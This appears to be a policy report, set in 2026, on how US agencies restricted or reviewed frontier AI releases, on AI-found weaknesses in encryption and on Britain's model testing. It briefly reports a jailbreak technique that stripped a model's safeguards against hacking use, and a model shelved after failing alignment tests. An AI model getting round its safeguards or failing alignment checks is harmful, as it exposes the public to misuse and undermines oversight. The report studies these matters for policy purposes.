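Officials had good reason to take a jailbreak seriously. Fable had hundreds of millions of potential users, and only its safeguards prevented them from using the hacking abilities of Mythos. A technique that removed all of those safeguards would have been an emergency. But if Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique gave users nothing they could not already get elsewhere, and withdrawing the model did little to improve security. Anthropic was testing its own product, so its results need outside confirmation.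 The company says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5 again, according to a Semafor report that Reddie (2026) discussed. GovConWire noted that the department did not explain how it had chosen them. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the control on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

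The Commerce Department lifted the export control on Fable 5 after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had also promised to give officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to supply staff and computing power for government tests. It had shared models with government testers for almost two years, so it might have promised much of this anyway. But it was not choosing freely, because the government was keeping its main product off the market when it made these promises.

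The order hurt the government too. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, although Lutnick had aimed the order at foreigners. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* reported that Britain's AISI, one of the few public bodies able to test the model, lost access as well. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, said in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). Such a review might have preserved the NSA's access. The lack of one also suggests that the agency Trump had just chosen to judge models' hacking skills had no formal part in the decision.

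### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. The day before, the White House offices of the national cyber director and the science adviser asked it to limit the release while the administration worked on its testing framework, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios wrote that this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. The offices did not order OpenAI to comply, and there is no sign that they invoked a law. According to Fortune (2026), they wanted to keep the model's hacking capabilities from criminals and hostile states.

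OpenAI complied and began with about 20 partners. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the government had to approve each customer. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it just sent a list. The records that the White House withheld from Protect Democracy make Axios' version more likely. The earliest message clearing partners dates from 25 June, the day of the reported request, though it may concern Mythos 5 instead.

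On 7 July an unnamed source told Axios that OpenAI had the "green light" for a broad launch (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI released the model on 9 July, 13 days later than planned.

This case tests Sacks's defence of the 30-day limit, that the review would not delay releases. OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the planned launch, and the public still waited almost two more weeks. Officials did not break a promise, because the framework did not yet exist, but a time limit prevents delays only if officials do not ask for more time when it runs out.

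OpenAI wrote that it did not want this kind of access process to become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and network defenders. However, an OpenAI executive told Politico in early June that the company would press for mandatory evaluations of advanced models, according to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*. A developer may prefer a compulsory test with known rules to a request with no end date.

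### Later models, and the report of rejections

Less is known about the government's part in later releases. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that on 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 generally and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners. Anthropic had been restricting its Mythos models since April for its own reasons, so the limit on Mythos 5.1 is not evidence of government pressure.

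Later that month Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's own standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. AISI reported on 1 December that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. A model that good at hacking would probably meet any sensible threshold for a covered frontier model, yet OpenAI put it on general sale. The NSA does not publish its designations, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agency reviewed the model before its release.

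On 6 December, VandeHei wrote in Axios that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the NSA's scrutiny to "a secret regulatory regime". He named no model, date or legal power, and did not attribute the claim to anyone. His article draws on conversations with unnamed people in Washington and San Francisco.

Part of the claim may refer to known cases. The government withdrew or delayed three models, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, which is arguably "several". The word "rejected" suggests that officials stopped a model the public never saw, which would be new. Two days later, the NSA said that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The agency was responding to reports that it had asked companies to pause research on encryption. Its denial does not settle whether the government rejected any models, because Commerce and the White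 House, not the NSA, imposed the restrictions in June, and either could have done so again.

Officials may well have asked for other delays in private, since they openly asked for one with GPT-5.6, but it remains unproven that they have refused a model outright. A letter like Lutnick's or confirmation from a developer would settle the question. Anthropic, whose shares have traded publicly since November, would probably have to tell investors if the government blocked an important product.

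### Where the pressure comes from

Export control law is the government's fastest tool, but it is poorly suited to AI models. Sending a copy of Fable's weights to Paris would clearly be an export, but when a user in Paris types a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and the user receives only an answer.

The regulations count the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The Harvard Law Review essay questions whether a model releases any technology by answering a question. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by distillation. But the same regulations let companies share the machine-readable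 form of a program with foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the government's authority at least plausible. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of Fable's answers might help someone build a controlled hacking tool. That argument better supports controlling those answers than banning every question from a foreigner. He also points out that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that existing law doesn't clearly cover it.

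A company would still struggle to win in court. In *50 U.S.C. § 4821*, Congress exempted the Commerce Department's export control work from most of the law people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies. A federal appeals court applied that exemption in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), a case about computer files for 3D-printed guns, and held that it could not review the decisions at issue. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded a clear limit in the statute. In 2022, Judge Katsas, who later wrote the supply-chain ruling against Anthropic, considered the second kind of claim from a textile company that Commerce had restricted over human rights. The company failed to get an injunction.

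Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its product on Fable 5, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued that the department had gone beyond what the export control statute and other laws allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). A week later Lutnick lifted the control. An order that takes effect in 90 minutes can work even if its legal basis is weak, because a lawsuit takes far longer.

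The government is also a customer, so it can hurt a company by taking its business away. Under NSPM-11, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Courts mostly let agencies choose their suppliers but can stop officials from using contracts to punish speech, as Judge Rita Lin did in Anthropic's case in California.

A supply-chain designation is easier to challenge, because the law lets the company go directly to a federal appeals court. Anthropic used this route against the Defense Department (*Brief of Petitioner*, 2026). The court reviewed the decision, which was made in March, but did not rule until September, when it upheld the designation.

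In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) looked for a law that would let the president order developers to submit their models for review, but found none that fit. The best candidate was the Defense Production Act, which President Joe Biden had used to require reports on AI tests. They thought it unlikely to support compulsory vetting, because Congress wrote it mainly to secure supplies for national defence. The lack of a suitable law may partly explain why Trump made the review voluntary.

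Developers also have reasons to cooperate. Ball and Frazier imagine a company that skips the tests days before an election and then gets the blame for attacks on voting systems. The Just Security article on the "chokepoint state" gives a less flattering reason, which is that the leading companies gain from helping to decide who gets the best models and on what terms. OpenAI's complaint suggests that this advantage has drawbacks. A company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge, so courts cannot easily review voluntary cooperation.

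### Is it a licence?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, has made the fullest case that the United States now licenses frontier models without admitting it. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the government's steps together created such a system, though no single step did. He says officials set the standard, choose who gets early access and decide when the public may have the model. He sees the order against Anthropic as a threat to every other developer, and notes that OpenAI accepted limits two weeks later. Conner made the same argument in Lawfare in October, so the two articles represent one critic.

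A licence normally involves a rule that forbids something without permission, an authority that can grant or refuse that permission, a refusal that has effect, and a way to appeal. The events of 2026 fit some parts of this description better than others.

| | Review under the executive order | Control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Request about GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | A secret threshold and an unpublished framework | General export regulations, not written for AI models | None known |
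| **Authority** | The NSA director, who can only designate a model | The Commerce Department, on a disputed reading of the law | Two White House offices |
| **Refusal with effect** | None, because the developer may release the model anyway | Yes, both models went offline | Only because OpenAI complied |
| **Appeal** | None in the order | Within the department, and to a court on narrow grounds | None |

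In June, Commerce did require Anthropic to have a licence to serve foreign customers, and Lutnick used the word "licence" in his letters. But the requirement lasted 18 days and applied to no other company. The review itself is not a licence, because it gives nobody the power to refuse.

Conner is right about the incentives. A developer that has watched the government switch off a competitor's product will want officials' approval before its own launch, even if access is voluntary under the order. But he goes too far in writing that Trump "has assumed control over the release" of powerful models. The public evidence for this is two cases within a month, both from before the framework was complete. More cases like GPT-5.6 would make his description accurate, but they are hard to count because the review is secret.

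Some critics object to the method more than the aim. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work for physical goods, which inspectors can trace by serial number, but not for software. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis for business clients, warns that such restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese ones sell competing models.

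Others think the danger justified acting. Sacks presented the export control as a last resort against a company that put its product ahead of safety. Although VandeHei talked of a secret regime, he called the government's work with the companies "smart, proactive thinking". Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he worries that Trump could use the same power to favour friends, for example by giving one political party's committee early access to a model before an election.

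Anthropic's position is close to this. On the night it withdrew Fable, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Developers already face some of the burdens of licensing, but they have few of the protections that a proper licensing law would give them, such as published criteria and someone to appeal to.

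### Attempts at a firmer basis

Senator Mark Warner has proposed making testing compulsory. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) would require developers to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The bill defines frontier models by their risk to national security, the economy or public health, so it could cover a model that helps people make biological weapons. It also covers open-weight models, which the current framework excludes.

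A new board at NIST would work out how to test models for dangerous abilities. Its members would come from NIST, Commerce, CISA, the NSA, the Treasury and outside government. NIST would also keep a public register of frontier models, and developers could contest having to register a model. This would give civilians more say than they have under Trump's order.

Under the bill, a developer that released a model without giving the NSA access would get seven days' notice to withdraw it and hand over access. After that it would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year, which a leading AI company could easily afford. The NSA could not refuse a release, so developers would have to submit to tests but would not need a licence. Oddly, the fine would run until the developer had obtained the agency's "voluntary security guidance", so the NSA could prolong the penalty by being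 slow to write it.

The demand for model weights is the bill's weakest point. An agency can test a model without holding a copy, and a store of every company's best models would be a very attractive target for foreign spies. The section on testing also sets no limit on what else the NSA may do with the weights, so the agency could use them for its own hacking.

Anthropic has circulated a different plan in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported that month, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick would have struggled to meet that test in June with a list of minor software flaws. The plan would not require evaluators to have a licence, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.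 It would also override some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording for this was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A judge can act within hours in an emergency, but by the time the government could prove that a catastrophe was imminent, it might be too late to recall the model.

Conner mentions two more bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these problems. He wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, provided the government discloses the restriction and courts can review it. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress must set the standards and the process if officials are to switch models on and off.

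The administration has preferred more voluntary commitments. On 29 September Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes in *What's In A Name?*. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before the standards are set.

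Auditors could make the arrangement firmer without a new law by reporting whether each company had given the government the access it promised. They would be less able to tell the public how officials had used that access, because only the companies have agreed to be audited.

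## What did the agencies do when AI found weaknesses in encryption?

On 2 December 2026 the NSA told the operators of national security systems to replace their older encryption faster, because AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had found such weaknesses. Neither the companies nor the agencies have said which algorithms are affected or how much an attack would cost. Outsiders have to rely heavily on the NSA to judge the danger, and the NSA has both strengthened and weakened public encryption.

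### What a weakness means

When a customer logs in to a bank, the browser and the bank need a shared secret key to scramble their traffic, but they have not agreed on one in advance and someone may be listening. In public-key cryptography, each side has a pair of numbers, a private key that it keeps to itself and a public key that it sends to the other. Each side combines its own private key with the other's public key to get the same secret, which an eavesdropper who saw only the public keys cannot work out. Similar mathematics produces digital signatures, which show that a website is the bank's or that a software update came from the manufacturer.

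This works because some calculations are easy to do but very hard to reverse. The RSA cipher relies on the difficulty of finding which two large prime numbers were multiplied to give a known product. In elliptic-curve cryptography, a computer starts from an agreed point on a curve and repeats a kind of addition a secret number of times. Anyone may see the end point, but working out the number of repetitions from it takes enormous effort.

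Many websites use a curve called P-256, whose keys are 256 bits long. The best published attack with an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. The table shows how a better method would help an attacker with an imaginary machine that performs a billion billion steps a second.

| Steps needed | Time to find one key |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | 11 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 40,000 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | Two weeks |
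| 2⁶⁴ | 18 seconds |

Cryptographers would call P-256 broken if someone found an attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Nobody could carry it out, but the curve would be much weaker than its designers promised. If an attack took 2⁸⁰ steps, a rich government could recover a few keys a month. Browsers make a new key for each session, so the government would have to choose its targets carefully. It might prefer the long-lived signing key of a company that vouches for websites, which would let it impersonate any of those websites.

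An eavesdropper can also record encrypted traffic now and wait for a better way to break it. If one arrives in 2032, the eavesdropper can read a message from 2026, even if the sender has since changed encryption. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed adding the years a message must stay secret to the years it will take to replace the encryption, then comparing the total with the time until a practical attack. A foreign ministry that needs ten years of secrecy and four years to change its systems is safe only if such an attack is at least 14 years away.

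Until 2026 most experts expected the attack to come from quantum computers, which could solve the problems behind both RSA and elliptic curves if anyone built one large enough. In 2024 NIST published its first standards for post-quantum cryptography. They mostly rely on different problems, involving lattices, which are grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

### From private talks to a public warning

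The US government was already planning to move to post-quantum cryptography. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14412, which told agencies to protect their most important systems with post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031, and to finish the move by 2035, according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026). In the autumn the NSA announced further measures under the order and presented them as protection against quantum computing.

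VandeHei, relying on unnamed people, wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had already been telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer that progress on the mathematics behind encryption was much faster than expected. The companies had not cracked any encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them paused.

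The report of a pause has some support. On 30 November The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), a post on a technical blog, quotes the article. Chen reportedly warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet" and listed problems to avoid, including those behind RSA, elliptic-curve and lattice cryptography. The quoted passages do not mention a government request, so OpenAI may have acted on its own.

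On the same day, Anthropic did publish one such finding, a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography, after showing the results to the government and a group of outside cryptographers. Because of the timing, many people mistakenly assumed that the official warning two days later was about this paper.

In that warning, the NSA called the companies' private discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. It said adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. It was also worried about equipment that checks signatures with a key built into the hardware, because if an attacker learned to forge such a signature, the owner might have to replace the whole device. The agency told operators to list the encryption in their systems, deal with the riskiest parts first and buy equipment that can switch to new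 algorithms.

In a much calmer second statement that day, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), NSA and CISA wrote that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true if an attack is possible but very expensive. But the NSA had signed both, and readers had no figures to help reconcile them. Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined Anthropic and OpenAI in backing the faster move, as Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

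Britain confirmed the discovery on 3 December. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the NCSC, told journalists the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The NCSC kept its target of moving the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, but Whitehouse said the discovery should end any idea that its deadlines were optional. He also said that about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. This is the clearest confirmation by a named official outside the United States, but it is not fully independent because the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

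Anthropic and OpenAI followed with their own statement on 5 December, saying they had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies brought forward the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, which suggests they take the findings more seriously than their reassurances imply.

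The White House circulated this statement along with one from Jay Clayton, the DNI, who wrote that it was "critical that the frontier model companies act responsibly". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described the two statements as an attempt to calm people after a week of mixed messages, during which the price of bitcoin had plunged. An unnamed US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay that people did not need to hoard food.

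VandeHei's article on the request for a pause appeared the next day. On 8 December, in the statement Lotz quoted, the NSA denied that it was slowing technology down. DiMolfetta noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. VandeHei had attributed the request to the administration, not specifically to the NSA, so his report and the denial could both be accurate.

### What outsiders have worked out

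The best public clues come from the NSA's technical guidance. The agency tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, and for several other methods that mostly use keys of about 256 bits. It accepts 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 as a temporary measure. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, concludes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He also thinks the attack works on ordinary computers, because the NSA did not report any leap in quantum computing.

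The guidance alone is weaker evidence than it looks. The NSA does not call these methods broken, and it had already dropped P-256 from its approved list in 2015. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that the agency usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving out the others does not mean they are insecure. The agency also had another reason to issue advice in December, which was the 1 January deadline for its newer list of approved algorithms that Otto (2026) mentions in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

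Other evidence supports Valsorda's view, however. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote on 3 December that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, in the cryptographers' sense of the word. According to int08h, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites, if they use P-256 keys after 15 March 2027. Google would be unlikely to make them replace their keys within months because of a rumour. A weakness in 256-bit curves is therefore likely, but there is no good public evidence of how serious it is. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, experts told Geller (2026) that nothing showed AI had cracked modern encryption.

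Several facts that would help to judge the danger are still secret:

- which algorithms the weaknesses affect, and whether the two companies found the same one;
- how many steps an attack takes, and whether anyone has carried it out on a full-sized key;
- whether an attacker needs only a public key, or also many signatures or a huge table calculated in advance;
- when the companies made the discoveries and told the government;
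- which companies, if any, paused their research, and for how long;
- whether the NSA already knew.

The last question has produced the most suspicion. The blogger Andy Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA dropped P-256 in 2015 because it knew of a weakness, then kept quiet so that it could read other people's messages. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new counts against this, though the NCSC may know only what the NSA chose to share. There is also an innocent explanation for the change. The NSA had allowed P-256 for Secret information and required P-384 for Top Secret, and it replaced this system with a single standard for both. No direct evidence supports Wang's theory, but the NSA's history makes it hard to dismiss.

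### The Data Encryption Standard

In the 1970s the US government chose a cipher from IBM as its Data Encryption Standard, which banks and companies then used for decades. The NSA advised on the design. According to a declassified history of the agency, IBM wanted a 64-bit key and the NSA wanted 48 bits, and they settled on 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every key was 256 times faster than it would have been with 64 bits. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two of the inventors of public-key cryptography, warned in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

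The NSA also helped IBM develop the lookup tables inside the cipher. These tables made the cipher stronger, although many academics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, and found that the standard resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, revealed in 1994 that his team had known of the technique since 1974. After discussions with the NSA, they had kept it secret and designed the tables to withstand it.

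So the NSA kept an important method secret for about 16 years, longer than Wang's theory requires. In the 1970s it protected the cipher against an attack known only to insiders, but kept the key short enough for an organisation with its resources to break. Its current guidance, by contrast, recommends larger keys and newer algorithms. That is hard to explain as an attempt to keep American systems readable, so it makes sense to follow the advice even without knowing the reasons for it.

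### From secrecy orders to voluntary review

Academic research on cryptography grew quickly after 1976, and the NSA tried to control it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid patent applicants from disclosing their inventions. In 1978 the NSA had secrecy orders issued against George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, for a cipher device, and against a group of inventors in Seattle for a voice scrambler. Both orders carried the threat of prison. After public protests, the government withdrew both within the year.

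The agency then tried persuasion. A committee that the American Council on Education had formed at the NSA's request recommended a voluntary system, which began in 1981. Researchers could send the agency their papers before publication and were free to refuse if it asked them to change or withhold something. Davida, who sat on the committee, dissented. The system did not always keep papers secret. In 1989 Xerox held back a paper on ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected, but someone gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

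The 2026 arrangement resembles voluntary review more than the secrecy orders. The NSA has an easier task now because it only has to persuade a few companies instead of hundreds of academics. These companies also have more reason to agree, since they need the government's goodwill when they release their next models, whereas a professor in 1981 could ignore the NSA with few consequences.

### Clipper and Dual_EC

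In 1993 President Bill Clinton's administration proposed the Clipper chip, an NSA design for encrypting phone calls with a secret cipher. Two government bodies would each hold half of every chip's key, so that investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T's Bell Laboratories found that a user could keep the strong encryption but block the government's access by forging a 16-bit code, which took at most about 65,000 attempts. Few people bought phones with the chip, and the government gave up the plan.

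Dual_EC's purpose, unlike Clipper's, was not stated openly. It was a random number generator that NIST included in a standard in 2006, largely at the NSA's urging. Encryption needs random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Dual_EC used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, and the NSA had supplied them without explaining where they came from. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever had chosen the points could know a secret number linking them and use it to predict all later output from a short sample.

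In September 2013 newspapers reported that files leaked by Edward Snowden described the NSA's efforts to influence encryption standards. NIST told people to stop using Dual_EC and later removed it from its standard. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product. Juniper, which makes network equipment, also used the generator. In 2012 intruders replaced one of the generator's points in Juniper's firewalls with their own. This gave them a way to read customers' protected traffic through a back door that the NSA had probably designed for itself.

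These two cases are good reasons to distrust secret designs from the NSA, but weaker reasons to distrust the new standards. International teams of researchers designed the main post-quantum algorithms, and other researchers spent years attacking them in a public competition. Anyone still suspicious can combine an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA used to advise against such hybrids. Valsorda noticed that its December guidance accepts them, including one that uses a 256-bit curve, because they are the quickest option for many organisations.

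The history matters most for claims that outsiders cannot test, such as the assurance that there is no immediate threat. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian complains that NIST, which owns the civilian standards, had posted only a short statement that named no algorithms. As a result, he writes, an agency many cryptographers distrust had become the best source of technical information. He understands that the cryptographers who know more have promised to keep quiet.

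### Publish, delay or classify

If the companies published the method, other researchers could check it, find out whether it works on related curves and look for ways to limit the damage. Organisations would know exactly what to replace first. But if a hostile government has the resources to carry out the attack, publishing would give it the method before most people had changed their encryption. Nobody can fix this kind of weakness with one patch, because millions of websites, bank cards, phones and industrial machines have to change. Soghoian fears that a rushed change will bring down important systems.

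These are good arguments for a delay, which is also normal for software flaws. Many researchers give a manufacturer 90 days before publishing. A delay until everyone has replaced their encryption would last until at least 2035 on the government's timetable, and the weaknesses are unlikely to stay secret that long. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, and both admitted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Knowing that a weakness exists may be almost enough for a competitor to find it. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky announced a serious flaw in the internet's address system but withheld the details to give people time to install patches. Others guessed the details, which leaked within two weeks.

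The findings could also be stolen. The companies say they have restricted access to them and tightened security around their strongest models. But their defences probably cannot stop the best state hackers, and a thief would need to take only a few pages of mathematics, not terabytes of weights. A pause in research would leave less to steal, but it would not protect what the companies have already found, and it would give a foreign laboratory time to catch up. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The statement appeared after the reported request for a pause, so the citation reads like a polite public objection.

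The government and the companies could have named the affected algorithms and given a rough cost for the attack while withholding the method. Any foreign intelligence agency with good mathematicians can already work out roughly where to look from the NSA's guidance. A hospital's IT manager is less likely to do so, so keeping the names secret probably harms defenders more than attackers. The companies could also support their cost estimate without revealing the method by solving puzzles that outsiders set on smaller curves. Anyone could quickly check the answers and see how far the method reaches.

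Keeping the method classified benefits the NSA more than the public. Because the agency spies as well as defends, it has an interest in being the only one who knows how to read an adversary's messages. In December it acted against that interest by urging people to stop using encryption it might be able to break. But it can still benefit from keeping the method secret, because foreign governments that are slow to switch will stay exposed, as will everything the agency has already recorded. Congress's five-year limit on keeping private communications exempts encrypted ones, so the NSA may hold a large archive that a new method would make readable.

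There is no evidence that the agency is using the companies' findings in this way, but there may be no procedure for deciding whether it should. Soghoian thinks that the Vulnerabilities Equities Process probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to help make these decisions, since the whole economy suffers when a weakness stays secret.

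### Could the government forbid publication?

American courts are very reluctant to allow prior restraint, an order that forbids someone to publish. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to treat a law that classified AI research as a prior restraint and to presume it unconstitutional. To justify the law, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of proof. In 1979 a judge did stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

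A working method for reading the world's bank traffic might pass the test. But the government would have trouble arguing this now, because three of its own agencies have publicly said there is no immediate and widespread threat.

Cryptographers have also won in court. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. In 1996 a federal court ruled that the program's source code was speech and that the rules were an unlawful prior restraint. An appeals panel largely agreed in 1999. The full appeals court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide. As Mark and Scher note, the case does not bind other courts.

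Under the executive order on classification that President Barack Obama signed in 2009, officials also cannot classify a company's discovery unless the government owns, produces or controls the information. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design no matter who discovers it. Mark and Scher see that act as a precedent for AI research. Congress has passed no similar law for cryptography, and one would be hard to enforce against mathematicians abroad.

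The government has a much stronger position once people agree to keep a secret. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without submitting it for review as he had promised. He had to hand over his earnings, although the government did not claim in the case that the book contained secrets. The security clearances the NSA was reportedly considering for AI researchers who work on cryptography could therefore matter more than any new law on publication. A researcher with a clearance normally signs an agreement like Snepp's and could remain bound by it after leaving the company.

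## How do Britain, other allies and China arrange this work?

Britain and most other American allies have civilian bodies test frontier models, with intelligence agencies in a supporting role. These bodies depend largely on American companies and the US government for early access to new models. The Chinese state has much more power over both models and software flaws, but its published review of models deals mainly with what chatbots say.

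### Britain's civilian tester

AISI's website still lists it under the science department, but its parent department may have changed, because a House of Commons committee now oversees a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

The institute has close links to the intelligence agencies. GCHQ's defensive arm, the NCSC, advises it on hacking tests, and the institute says some of its policy and operations staff come from the national security community. Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, was its interim director in early 2026, according to an online encyclopaedia entry, *AI Security Institute*. The agencies also belong to a separate research partnership, the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government launched in November 2024. Plexal's *A public-private partnership dedicated to advancing AI security* lists Oxford University and the Alan Turing Institute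 among the other members.

In practice AISI finds out what a model can do, and the NCSC tells organisations how to respond. When AISI reported in December that two models had beaten its hardest hacking test, the NCSC responded by publishing *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which it warned that progress in frontier models changes the risks every organisation faces. In October the two bodies and the Cabinet Office jointly issued *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). On the same day, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the AI minister, Narayan, promised a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents.

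Companies voluntarily give AISI their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI signed non-binding memorandums with the British government in 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but note that it has no legal power to demand access. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed this among the gaps in British law, along with the lack of a "power to stop".

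AISI relies on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests, so it has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. It still publishes far more than the NSA does. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, and it gives away some of its testing software. Its hacking tests are the best public example of the kind of evaluation the NSA carries out in secret.

### From puzzles to simulated networks

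AISI began testing models' hacking skills in 2023 by asking them questions. It then used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. These challenges test one skill at a time. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that they were also too simple and unrealistic, and barely represented the monitoring that real attackers face.

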